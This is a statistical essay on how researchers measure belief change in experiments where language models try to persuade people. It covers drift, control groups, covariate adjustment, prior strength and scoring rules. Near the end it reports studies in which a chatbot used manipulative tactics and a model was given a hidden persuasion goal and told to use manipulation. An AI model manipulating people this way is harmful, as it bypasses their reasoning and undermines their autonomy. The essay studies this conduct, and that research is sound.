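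No significant drift appeared over the first five minutes, perhaps because people remembered their answers and repeated them. If so, short experiments will often have less drift than the 4 points calculated above, and the drift will grow by the time of a follow-up survey. This growth would be especially misleading in studies of how long persuasion lasts, because it could hide a fading effect.

One of the study's main measures, the persuasion index, doesn't account for these drifts. Teng and colleagues calculated it as the change in a rating as a proportion of the first rating. In the persuasion condition, they counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive. In the control condition, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Drift therefore adds up in the persuasion condition but mostly cancels in the control condition, so subtracting one index from the other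 doesn't remove it. They could fix this by scoring each control rating according to the side the chatbot would have taken.

The supplementary analysis is sounder. It compares persuaded and control ratings that started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the conversation, the persuaded ratings had moved further than the control ratings among both high starters (p = 0.045) and low starters (p = 0.008). This supports a real immediate effect, although the evidence from high starters is weak.

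The evidence that the effect strengthened over two weeks is less convincing. Among high starters, the persuaded group's ratings stayed roughly level between the second and third measurements while the control group's fell, a significant difference (p = 0.033). Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. However, the gap between the conditions narrowed, as it would if some of the persuasion wore off while ratings continued to drift down.

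### Can researchers leave out the control group?

Assigning participants to a control group leaves fewer persuasive conversations to study, so researchers have a reason to omit one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had no control group because controls in earlier experiments of the same kind had shown "essentially no belief change". Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it.

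As in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, comparing the two arms cancels the drift but gives only the sum of the two effects. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points in one arm and fell by 12.1 in the other, and the researchers found no significant difference in size. If everyone would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, like the control group in *Just the Facts*, the effects would be 15.0 and 10.7 points. Such a small drift hardly affects the conclusion that the model persuaded people in both directions, but it does affect the conclusion that it did so about equally well.

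The controls in *Just the Facts* also started much higher, with first ratings averaging about 81 compared with 55 among the uncertain participants. They drifted so little because Costello and colleagues' minimum rating of 50 excluded only 126 of the 1,167 people who had reached that stage. If those 126 gave an average rating of 30, the average before exclusions was about 75. With a reliability of 0.8, the remaining people's ratings would be expected to fall by about 1.1 points, close to the observed 1.4. A stricter entry rule, such as a minimum rating of 80, would have selected more people whose first ratings were inflated by noise and produced a larger fall.

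An average change of zero among controls is therefore reassuring only for some ways of scoring the treated group. If the model always argues against the claim, the ordinary average shift among controls is the right number to subtract. If the model argues against each person's starting side, that average can be zero even when controls drift substantially toward the side the model would have argued for. For example, a control group with equal numbers of the four types of people in the first table would have an average shift of zero but an average direction-aligned shift of 6 points.

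### Choosing the comparison

Suppose a model really moves everyone 5 points toward its side and always argues against the starting side, with the same mean, spread and reliability as before. Different analyses would then give these results:

| Analysis | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Average direction-aligned shift in the treated group | 9 |
| The same, minus the control group's ordinary average shift | 9 |
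| Ordinary average shift in the treated group, minus the same in the control group | 0 |
| Direction-aligned shift in the treated group, minus the control group's shift scored by the same rule | 5 |
| Second rating in treated versus control, both scored by the same rule and adjusted for the first rating | 5 |

The third analysis gives zero because the model pushed half of the people up and half of them down. The last two are both correct on average. To adjust for the first rating, the researcher fits a regression:

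second rating = *a* + *b* × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + *c* × (first rating) + error

Statisticians call this covariate adjustment, or ANCOVA, and *b* is the estimated effect. Subtracting the first rating from the second is equivalent to assuming that *c* is 1. The regression instead estimates *c* from the data, and without scale limits *c* will be close to the reliability.

Comparing shifts and adjusting for first ratings as a covariate give different results when one group starts higher by chance. If the treated group's first ratings average 3 points more than the control group's, its second ratings should average only 2.4 points more if the treatment has no effect, because part of the lead was noise. Covariate adjustment subtracts those 2.4 points, while comparing shifts subtracts all 3 and underestimates the effect by 0.6 points.

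Covariate adjustment is also slightly more precise than comparing shifts. With 100 people in each group and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error of the effect is 3.5 points when researchers compare only second ratings, 2.2 when they compare shifts and 2.1 when they adjust for the first rating. If the correlation between the two ratings is below 0.5, comparing shifts is less precise than comparing only second ratings.

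Researchers can also use the shift as the outcome and adjust for the first rating, as Orchinik and Rand did in their second experiment. This gives the same estimate of *b* as using the second rating, because subtracting the first rating from both sides of the equation only lowers *c* by 1.

Comparing treated people with controls within bands of starting belief shows whether the effect differs between bands, which an overall estimate does not. Among people who start near 90, controls might fall by 8 points and treated people by 13, which gives an effect of 5. Among people who start near 60, controls might fall by 2 points and treated people by 7, so the effect would also be 5 despite the smaller falls. As with exclusions, researchers must base the bands on the first rating.

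The first study in *Just the Facts* found that belief fell at every starting level, but without a control group it could not show how much of each fall would have happened anyway. In the second study, the effect relative to controls did not vary significantly with participants' initial belief rating.

Each band needs a lot of people. Even with 100 treated people and 100 controls in each band, the difference between two bands' effects would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a real difference of 4 points would usually go undetected.

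If a study chose the direction of the model's argument by which side of 50 people started on and had no control group, comparing people who started just below and just above 50 may still separate persuasion from regression to the mean. Without persuasion, people who start at 49 and 51 should give nearly the same second rating. The model argues for a higher rating with one group and a lower rating with the other, so a sudden jump in second ratings at 50 is evidence of persuasion. This approach, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only on people near the middle, and it works poorly if many of them start at exactly 50.

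### Lord's paradox

Comparing shifts between groups and adjusting for the first rating can give different answers when people weren't randomly assigned to the groups. This is Lord's paradox, named after the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who illustrated it with the weights of male and female students at the start and end of a year. Neither group's average weight changed, so comparing weight changes showed no difference. But among students with the same starting weight, men ended up heavier than women, so adjusting for starting weight showed a difference.

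The same thing would happen in a persuasion study that let people choose whether to talk to a model. Suppose those who choose to talk average 60 and those who decline average 40, and neither average changes. Comparing the groups' average shifts then gives no effect. But with a reliability of 0.8 within each group, talkers who started at 50 regress toward 60 and average 52 afterward, while decliners who started at 50 regress toward 40 and average 48. Covariate adjustment therefore gives an effect of 4 points. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how the talkers' scores would have changed without the conversation, and the data can't show which assumption is true.

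Randomisation mostly resolves the paradox. Treated people and controls come from the same population, so they regress toward the same mean and both methods estimate the same effect. But the problem can return if many people drop out of one arm, or if researchers compare groups they didn't randomise, such as believers and sceptics.

Random assignment also doesn't help if the treatment has already affected the "first" rating. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, measured belief change between two surveys, but participants took the first one after completing one of the tasks. Comparing shifts suggested that the training had changed people's beliefs, but covariate adjustment showed no significant effect on any of the four beliefs. The researchers concluded that the shifts were probably a recovery from a low point after the first task. A rating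 taken before any part of the intervention would have made this explanation much easier to check.

### Designing the problem out

The most direct solution is to assign the model's side at random, regardless of the person's first rating. Drift then raises the measured effect in some conversations and lowers it in others, and cancels on average. However, many people will hear arguments for something they already believe, and those near the end of the scale can't move much further that way. Researchers who mainly care about changing minds can have the model oppose the person's starting side more often, for example in 80% of conversations. They then need to compare the two directions among people with similar first ratings, or weight the data to correct for the unequal chances.

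A control group is still useful because it lets researchers measure the effect in each direction separately. Controls should have a neutral conversation of about the same length, to give them as much time to forget their first answer, and should answer every follow-up survey. If the model's side depends on the first rating, researchers should assign each control the side the model would have taken, using the same random draw for people who start in the middle.

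The control group also has to be large enough to measure the drift. With the numbers used here, the average drift across nine controls would have a standard error of about 5 points, which is more than the drift itself. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 230 controls.

Better measurement reduces the drift. In the first three studies of their comparison with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three items. If each item had a reliability of 0.8 and independent noise, averaging three would raise the reliability to 0.92 and cut the drift from 4 points to 1.4. The gain would be smaller if a passing mood affected all three answers.

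Researchers can reduce the expected drift further, to zero, by asking the same question twice before the conversation and using one answer to choose the model's side and the other as the starting point for the shift. Noise in the answer that determines the side may still make it the "wrong" one, but it no longer affects the shift. If researchers instead averaged the two answers and used the average for both purposes, about 2 points of expected drift would remain.

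The correlation between the two answers also gives an estimate of the measure's reliability, which researchers otherwise have to guess. They should put some unrelated questions between the two answers, because people who remember their first answer will repeat it and make the measure look more reliable than it is.

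## Measuring how strong a prior belief is and what strength does

Asking the same question twice shows how steady a person's ratings are, but it doesn't measure prior strength, which is how much evidence it would take to change those ratings. Two people might both answer 80 every time, yet one might change their mind after the first good counterargument while the other barely adjusts their rating.

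### Four meanings of a strong belief

Some studies measure strength by prior extremity, the distance between the first rating and the middle of the scale, because this needs no extra question. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) define "belief strength" as a rating's distance from 50, so ratings of 10 and 90 both have a strength of 40. They also describe this number as participants' confidence. Their slider could not rest on 50, so even people with no opinion had to lean one way.

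Certainty is how sure people are of their answer. People easily confuse it with extremity because rating scales often measure confidence already. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants for their "level of confidence" that a statement was true, so a rating of 95 meant near-certainty that a conspiracy was real. A rating of 50 is harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who had studied the evidence and found it evenly balanced or from someone who had never thought about it. To tell them apart, researchers need to ask a second question about the answer itself, such as how sure people are that they would still give it after reading more.

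Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the unseen method behind an AI's advice), asked participants how confident they were in their own first estimates, but only after each person had made 160 estimates. The answers therefore reflect general confidence, not the strength of any one belief. Certainty questions also have ceilings. In the experiments on core political issues described earlier, about two-thirds of participants chose 100, the top of the scale.

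Personal importance is how much a belief matters to the person who holds it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 8, how important the theory was to their "personal beliefs or understanding of the world". People can care a great deal about a question and still be unsure of the answer, as a parent choosing a school might be.

Issue familiarity is how much a person already knows about an issue, including arguments they have met before. Costello and colleagues measured one part of it, prior exposure to counterarguments, by averaging agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. One was about having heard many counterarguments, and the other was about having discussed the belief with people who didn't share it. They asked about importance and exposure before the conversation, which is essential because the conversation could change the answers.

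These measures overlap only partly. Everyone in *Just the Facts* had a first rating of 50 or more, so a higher rating was also a more extreme one. The correlation between first rating and importance was 0.41, so each accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the other. The correlation between extremity and importance would probably be higher in a sample that included disbelievers, but neither measure would be a good substitute for the other.

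### Two people who both say 80

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate that a job-training scheme finds work for 80% of its participants. Ana has heard about 10 participants, 8 of whom found work. Ben has seen records of 100, 80 of whom found work. A language model then tells both of them about 10 more participants, none of whom found work, and both accept these cases as a fair sample.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown proportion. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and we can read it as the belief of someone who has counted *a* cases in favour and *b* against. Ana's belief is Beta(8, 2) and Ben's is Beta(80, 20), so both have a mean of 80%. Updating by Bayes's rule means adding new cases to these counts. After ten new cases against, Ana moves to Beta(8, 12), with a mean of 40%, and Ben moves to Beta(80, 30), with a mean of about 73%. They gave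 the same first rating and accepted the same evidence, but Ana's shift is more than five times as large.

For a person who has already counted *N* cases and hears about *n* more:

shift = *n*/(*N* + *n*) × (share of new cases in favour − first rating)

The fraction *n*/(*N* + *n*) is the share of the distance to the new evidence that the person moves. It is one half for Ana and one eleventh for Ben. The second factor is the distance itself, which is 80 points for both. Here are the same ten cases applied to two more people:

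| Prior | First rating | Rating after ten cases against | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 80 | 73 | −7 |
| Beta(19, 1) | 95 | 63 | −32 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The person at 95 moves much further than the person at 50, because an extreme belief can rest on less evidence than a moderate one. We therefore can't predict the shift from the first rating unless we also know something about the belief's strength. In a group split equally between people like Ana and people like Ben, the average fall would be 24 points, but nobody would move by close to that amount. A researcher might conclude that half the group was gullible, although everyone had weighed the evidence in the same way.

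Equally strong evidence still multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but the ten cases are weaker evidence for Ben than for Ana because he has a hundred others to weigh them against. Ana's odds that the next participant will find work fall from 4:1 to 2:3, a factor of one-sixth. Ben's fall from 4:1 to 8:3, a factor of two-thirds.

Researchers could measure this kind of strength by asking for a range as well as a best estimate. Ana should be 90% sure that the true figure lies between about 57% and 96%, and Ben that it lies between about 73% and 86%. If *m* is a person's estimate as a proportion and *s* is the standard deviation of their belief, then

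*N* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1

Ana's standard deviation is about 0.12 and Ben's is about 0.04, which correspond to roughly 10 and 100 cases. People may state ranges that are too narrow, so these counts may be too high, but they could still show who holds a view more firmly.

The example also shows how the four measures differ. Extremity depends on the mean of the belief, and certainty on the number of cases behind it. Familiarity affects how much of the evidence is new. If the two failures Ana already knew about were among the ten, only the other eight would move her, and she would fall to 44% instead of 40%. Importance doesn't appear in the calculation. If people move less on questions they care about, either they have gathered more evidence about them or they are resisting for some other reason.

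The analogy is limited because support for a policy depends partly on values. A conviction that punishment should be harsh doesn't rest on a number of cases. Prior strength is still meaningful for such beliefs, but researchers can't convert it into a count.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Wu and colleagues found that people with more extreme views changed them less. They had 304 Americans each rate 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, read a short AI-written response to each claim, and rate the claim again. Ratings shifted toward the AI's side by an average of 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions. The shift was 3.1 points smaller for each one-unit rise in extremity (the unit is presumably one standard deviation). People who started within 25 points of the middle of the scale also shifted more than those who started further out.

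This result could reflect the limits of the scale rather than extreme views being harder to move, because the analysis combined responses that agreed with participants and responses that disagreed. The AI took the participant's side in half of the opinion trials and in 63% of the factual ones, where it was always right. Suppose every response moves people 15 points toward its side. A person at 60 moves 15 points whether the AI agrees or not. A person at 95 moves 15 points if it disagrees but only 5 if it agrees, because the scale ends at 100. With equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing responses, the person at 95 moves 10 points on average and seems more resistant. Wu and colleagues adjusted for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them, but they estimated a single slope for both situations.

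They also found that people with extreme views were less likely to change sides, partly because they have further to move. Someone at 55 has to move 6 points to change sides, while someone at 90 has to move more than 40. In *Just the Facts*, the same problem affects the share of believers who stop believing. In the standard conversation of the first study, 10 of the 18 people who started at exactly 50 ended below 50, compared with 52 of the 315 who started higher. Costello and colleagues therefore excluded people who started at 50 from the reported share.

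Wu and colleagues found that people with less extreme views were also more likely to move away from the AI's side, even after adjusting for whether they had misread its position. This fits the idea that moderate ratings reflected weaker views, which should be easier to move in either direction, but careless answers would produce the same pattern.

Kovach and colleagues found the largest shifts among people with extreme views. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant", which used an image-recognition system and not a language model, then announced that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The researchers paid bonuses that rewarded honest estimates. The resulting 60,252 pairs of estimates gave these average changes:

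| First estimate | AI's recommendation | Average change toward the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | 29.2 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | 8.0 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | 20.0 |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | 7.8 |

When the AI confirmed an estimate of 90% or more, people changed it by an average of only 0.8 points, ignoring direction.

These changes are very different from what Bayes's rule would give. The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was: it said "over 21" for about 83% of people who were over 21, and for about 30% of those who weren't. That recommendation should therefore multiply the odds by about 2.8, raising an estimate of 2.5% to 6.6% and one of 45% to 69%. The actual changes were far too large at the extreme and too small near the middle. Participants who were told the accuracy rates revised their estimates much as the others did.

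The extreme estimates were probably weakly held. Participants typically gave their first estimate four seconds after the round began, and these were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI. Someone may glance at a stranger, give 97% for a judgment about their age, and abandon it at the first sign of disagreement. Kovach and colleagues saw the same pattern when they split the data by participants' stated confidence, but the confidence question can't be used to identify which of a person's 160 estimates were firm.

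Regression to the mean could also contribute. A contradiction may have made people reconsider a hasty answer, which would tend to bring extreme estimates back toward the middle whatever the AI had said. People whose estimate the AI confirmed had little reason to reconsider, so their tiny changes don't show what reconsidering would do. Testing this would require asking a group to reconsider without giving them a recommendation.

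### How both results can be true

How much a person's view shifts depends on how far it is from the AI's position and what share of that distance the person is willing to move. A stronger prior reduces that share, but a more extreme view increases the distance whenever the AI disagrees. When the AI agrees, a person with an extreme view has little distance to move and little room left on the scale.

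Suppose the AI argues for one end of the scale, and people move some share of the way toward it:

| First rating | Share of the distance moved | Shift if the AI agrees | Shift if the AI disagrees | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 95 | 20% | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| 95 | 15% | 0.8 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

Compared with the person at 60, the person in the last row moves further when the AI disagrees, as in the face experiment, but less on average across both kinds of response, as in Wu and colleagues' study. The person in the last row is also more resistant, because they give up a smaller share of the distance. A larger shift therefore doesn't always mean a weaker belief.

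In the face experiment, extreme and moderate estimates seem to have been about equally resistant. A recommendation of "more likely over 21" doesn't mean certainly over 21, so the AI's position fell short of the end of the scale. Kovach and colleagues estimated that people stopped revising upward once their first estimate was above 62%, and stopped revising downward once it was below 31%. If we treat those points as the AI's positions, people who started at 2.5% were 59.5 points from 62% and moved 29.2 points, or 49% of the distance. People who started at about 45% were 17 points away and moved 8.0, or 47%. For "under 21" recommendations, the shares were 30% at the extreme and about 33% near the middle. Distance can therefore account for almost all of the difference in how far the two groups moved.

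This explanation also agrees with a comparison of updating rules. Two rules in which people move part of the way toward a belief consistent with the recommendation predicted average estimates better than a flexible version of Bayes's rule did.

It shows only that the two experiments are compatible. Wu and colleagues' participants may have had better reasons for their extreme ratings than people guessing ages from photographs had for their guesses. Estimating separate slopes for trials in which the AI agreed and disagreed would show how much of their result came from resistance. If extreme views still moved less when the AI disagreed, despite being further from the AI's position, that would be much better evidence that they were strong.

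### The psychedelics ballot measure

The ballot-measure experiment by Lin and colleagues is easy to misread for similar reasons. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs in 2024, 501 people rated their support for the measure from 0 to 100, talked to a language model and rated it again. Their first rating determined which models they could be assigned. Strong opponents talked either to a model arguing for a yes vote or to a control model, which argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters talked either to a model arguing for a no vote or to the control model. Everyone else talked to a model arguing for a yes or no vote, and none of them talked to the control model.

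| Starting support | People | Comparison | Difference in final support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | Yes model minus control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | Yes model minus no model | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | 209 | No model minus control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

Each comparison is sound because Lin and colleagues randomised people within each group. But the data don't show that people in the middle were the easiest to persuade, even though their number is the largest of the three. Their 22.7 points combine two effects, as do the gaps between opposed models in the election experiments, and one effect may be much larger than the other. The average of the two effects is half the gap, or 11.4 points (8.5 to 14.2), which is below the estimate for strong opponents.

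The ranking is still not fair after halving the middle figure, because opponents heard the case for legalisation and supporters heard the case against it. The gap between 14.8 and 5.6 could therefore mean that the case for legalisation was better. The gap is also imprecise. Treating the groups as independent gives a difference of 9.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 19. The limits of the scale are a less likely explanation, because both groups had at least 80 points of room to move in the direction of the argument.

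The conversations may have differed too. Lin and colleagues gave the model each person's initial rating and told it to keep people engaged, particularly those with very strong views (for example, ratings below 5 or above 95). A model following these instructions might do more to engage some people than others.

The order of the groups also changes with the question. When Lin and colleagues asked about attitudes to legalising psychedelics in general, the difference was 17.2 points for strong opponents, 16.1 for the middle group and 5.1 for strong supporters. Strong opponents had the largest difference even before halving the middle group's figure.

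To compare the groups properly, the researchers would need a control conversation for people in the middle, and ideally both kinds of argument in every group. They would also need to measure how strongly people held their views, since "strong opponent" here means only a rating below 20. Some opponents may have thought little about psychedelics, and some supporters may have had personal experience of them. Before the conversation, participants explained their views in writing, and the instructions asked whether those views came from experience, research, other people or the news. Coding these answers would give at least a rough measure of familiarity.

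### What moderated the effect on conspiracy beliefs

*Just the Facts* is the most useful of these studies for comparing different kinds of strength, because it measured several of them before the conversation and had a control group. A moderator is a characteristic measured before treatment that goes with a larger or smaller effect. This table shows how the 13-point effect in the second study, which compared 336 people who had the standard conversation with 203 controls, varied with the characteristics most relevant to strength and with trust in AI:

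| Characteristic | Change in effect per standard deviation (95% confidence interval) | Effect when low | Effect when high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First belief rating | −0.9 (−3.8 to 2.0) | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| Personal importance | −2.4 (−5.4 to 0.6) | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Prior exposure to counterarguments | −0.7 (−3.5 to 2.1) | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Thinks past counterarguments were weak | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.6) | 16.4 | 9.4 |
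| Has seriously considered being wrong | 2.7 (0.1 to 5.4) | 10.7 | 16.2 |
| Friends and family share the belief | −1.8 (−4.8 to 1.2) | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Trust in generative AI | 1.9 (−1.2 to 5.0) | 11.3 | 15.2 |

"Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. Costello and colleagues chose all these analyses after seeing the data, and none of the results in the table remained significant after they corrected for testing 12 characteristics.

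Only the difference between men and women remained significant after that correction. The effect was 17.3 points among women and 8.9 among men, but the researchers found no such difference in their first study or in two earlier conspiracy experiments, and they sensibly declined to interpret it. The effect did not vary significantly with age, religiosity, party or education, although it was smaller among more educated people and that result was close to significant (p = 0.056).

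The evidence on importance is stronger than the table suggests. One of the earlier conspiracy experiments found that the effect fell by 3.1 points per standard deviation of importance (1.2 to 5.0). Averaging that result with the table's 2.4 points, weighted by precision, gives a fall of about 2.9 points (1.3 to 4.5). A shorter treatment in *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message, also worked less well on important beliefs. People therefore probably do change their beliefs less on theories that matter to them, but the standard conversation still lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group among those who called their theory very or extremely important.

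Combining *Just the Facts* with the two earlier experiments, for a total of 2,594 people, also made the role of trust in AI clearer. The effect rose by 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, but it was still 10.7 points among people with low trust. In one of the earlier experiments, the effect also rose by 3.7 points for each standard deviation in how willing people said they were to revise their beliefs in the light of evidence. But the researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led some people to describe themselves as more open-minded.

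### What the null result on familiarity can exclude

Costello and colleagues found no significant sign that the conversation had less effect on people who already knew the counterarguments, but their confidence interval includes differences that would matter in practice. At its lower end, the effect would be 16.6 points among people with low exposure to the counterarguments and 9.7 among people with high exposure, which is 42% less. The interval excludes a larger drop and a large difference in the opposite direction.

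The exposure measure was also noisy, with an estimated reliability of 0.62, and random noise in a moderator makes its apparent influence smaller. Dividing the estimate and its interval by the square root of the reliability, about 0.79, corrects for this and widens the interval to −4.4 to 2.6 points per standard deviation of true exposure. At the lower end of that interval, the effect would be 17.5 points among people with low exposure and 8.7 among people with high exposure. The study therefore can't confidently rule out that familiarity halves the effect.

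The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no moderation by about 12 to 1. But under the alternative hypothesis, a change of 20 points per step on the five-point exposure scale would be unremarkable, even though the entire effect of the conversation was only 13 points. The Bayes factor is therefore good evidence against moderation that large, but much weaker evidence against a change of 2 or 3 points per step.

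Familiarity with the counterarguments could also have reduced the effect while willingness to reconsider increased it, so that the two influences cancelled out. People who had heard more counterarguments were somewhat more likely to have seriously considered that they might be wrong (correlations of 0.35 and 0.30 with the two exposure statements), and people who had considered this seemed to move more.

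The sample also includes only people who still believed the theory, so it excludes anyone who had given it up after hearing a convincing counterargument. Believers with high exposure had heard counterarguments and kept their belief, so we might expect them to be especially hard to persuade. The conversation worked nearly as well on them, which is more surprising given this selection and suggests that the arguments they had heard before were not very good or not very similar to the model's.

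Costello and colleagues also note that their questions recorded how much counterargument people remembered, not its quality or whether it matched what the model said. A person who has often heard that "the moon landing was obviously real" may never have heard why the flag seemed to wave. In the earlier example, Ana's shift is smaller because she has already counted the particular cases she hears about, and a general question about past exposure barely captures this.

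A better test would measure familiarity with specific arguments. Before the conversation, researchers could show people short labels for the main arguments against a claim and ask which ones they know, including a few invented labels to catch people who tick everything. They could then randomly assign the model to use only arguments a person had ticked or only arguments they hadn't. This would separate the effect of an argument's novelty from the effect of being the kind of person who tends to have heard it, provided the familiar and unfamiliar arguments were equally good. They could check this by using many arguments and comparing each one's effect on people who knew it with its effect on people who didn't.

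## Choosing the score that summarises belief change

After the conversations, a researcher has two ratings from each person and needs one number for the whole group. Hölbling and colleagues found that the seven studies in their meta-analysis used different measures of persuasion, including attitude change, policy support, compliance and how effective people thought a message was, so they had to choose the outcome from each study that was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour. Even researchers who all use a 0 to 100 scale summarise the ratings differently, and their choice of summary can determine which of two AI systems looks more persuasive.

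### Average movement toward the AI's side

The most common score is the mean direction-aligned shift:

average of *s* × (second rating − first rating)

where *s* is +1 if the AI argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses this formula and sets *s* to +1 for everyone who starts at 50 or below and −1 for everyone else. This has the persuader argue against each person's starting side, so the score needs a control group scored by the same rule.

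This score measures how far the group as a whole moved toward the AI's position. Random noise in the ratings averages out, but real movements in opposite directions also cancel.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal (standard deviation 25.0), and people with it moved 3.3 points (standard deviation 22.6). If the shifts followed a bell curve, about 27% of people without the interface and 44% of those with it moved away from the chatbot's goal. Some of them resisted and others just placed the slider differently, but readers can't tell from the averages that anyone moved away.

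### Average movement in any direction

The mean absolute shift ignores the sign of each person's shift, so a fall of 10 and a rise of 10 both count as 10. Opposite movements no longer cancel, but neither does noise. If nobody is persuaded and the shifts are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, the mean absolute shift is

10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8 points

Here is the score for three true effects and two amounts of noise:

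| True effect on everyone | Noise with a standard deviation of 10 | Noise with a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 17.9 |

Scoring persuasion by absolute shift can rank an AI that persuades nobody above one that moves everyone 10 points. The first scores 16 if its participants use the slider carelessly, while the second scores less than 12 if its participants are careful. Subtracting a control group's absolute shift doesn't solve the problem, because a true effect of 5 then appears as 1 or less.

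The choice of score would also affect how effective the interface that points out manipulation appears. The interface reduced the direction-aligned shift by 78%. By the same calculation, if shifts follow a bell curve, it would have reduced the mean absolute shift by only 23%, from about 23.6 points to 18.2.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports mean absolute shifts of 15.8 and 15.7 points for two models, but noise alone could produce these numbers. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), which used simulated people, has a related problem. Its main score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between a simulated person's chances of giving each of five answers before and after an argument. This score does not capture the direction of the change or the order of the answers. A simulated person who starts out certain of "agree" gets the same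 score for becoming certain of "strongly agree" as for becoming certain of "strongly disagree".

Absolute change is better as a supplement to signed change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals, analysed the signed change in attitude and put the absolute change in an appendix.

### Share of the available room used

Some researchers allow for the limits of the scale by dividing each shift by the room available. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which tested persuasion between AI systems, calls this Normalized Change. On a 0 to 100 scale, with the AI arguing for the claim, the formula is:

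(second rating − first rating) / (100 − first rating) if the rating rises or stays the same

(second rating − first rating) / (first rating) if it falls

Dividing a person's change by the room left on the scale gives the same score, one half, to someone who goes from 50 to 75 and someone who goes from 90 to 95. This makes sense if people move some fraction of the way toward the end of the scale. But an AI's position may fall short of the end, as it did in the experiment on guessing ages from faces. In that experiment, people who started at 2.5% moved 30% of the way to 100%, and people who started at about 45% moved only 15% of the way, although the two groups seemed about equally resistant.

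Noise causes a more serious problem, because the two halves of the formula have different denominators. Suppose nobody is persuaded, but each answer is equally likely to rise or fall by 5 points. A person who starts at 90 scores either +50% or −6%, an average of +22%, while a person who starts at 10 averages −22%. A sample that mostly agrees with the AI at the start will therefore seem persuaded, and one that mostly disagrees will seem to have moved further away from the AI's position. Dividing the group's total movement by its total room avoids this bias and keeps people with very little room from dominating the result.

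The persuasion index that Teng and colleagues used for moral ratings looks similar, but it divides the change by the starting rating rather than by the room left to move. On their scale from 1 to 9, someone who rises from 2 to 4 scores 1.0, and someone who falls from 8 to 6 scores 0.25. Both moved 2 points out of a possible 7, so the index makes people who start low look easier to persuade.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

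A researcher can also count the people who moved toward the AI's side, who ended on it, or who crossed over to it from the other side. These counts are easy to explain, and they suit yes-or-no decisions, such as a vote.

A score that counts how many people end on the model's side needs a comparison group. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), 53.7% of the conversations in which a model advocated a position ended with the person on the model's side. If a coin toss had determined the model's side, about half would have ended there even if nobody had changed their mind. The study's main analysis instead compared the odds of moving toward the advocated side.

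Counting also discards the size of each person's shift. If shifts are normally distributed and the effect is small, a researcher who records only whether each person moved toward the AI's position needs about 57% more participants for the same precision. Counts of people who changed sides also depend on how many people started close to the middle.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no scores to study Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their support for a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated their preference between two invented food supplements. All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

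About a third of the participants then read six information cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In the explicit steering condition, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, which they define roughly as those that bypass a person's reasoning. In the condition without explicit steering, they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

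The researchers scored each person in one of two ways. People who started at exactly 50, or on the side that the AI or cards favoured, counted as "strengthening" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. People who started on the opposite side counted as "flipping" if they crossed the middle. The table shows the share of people who strengthened or flipped and, for the two AI conditions, the odds ratio compared with the cards. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high as with the cards.

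| Outcome | Cards | AI without explicit steering: share, odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | AI with explicit steering: share, odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55%, 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 56%, 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46%, 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49%, 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
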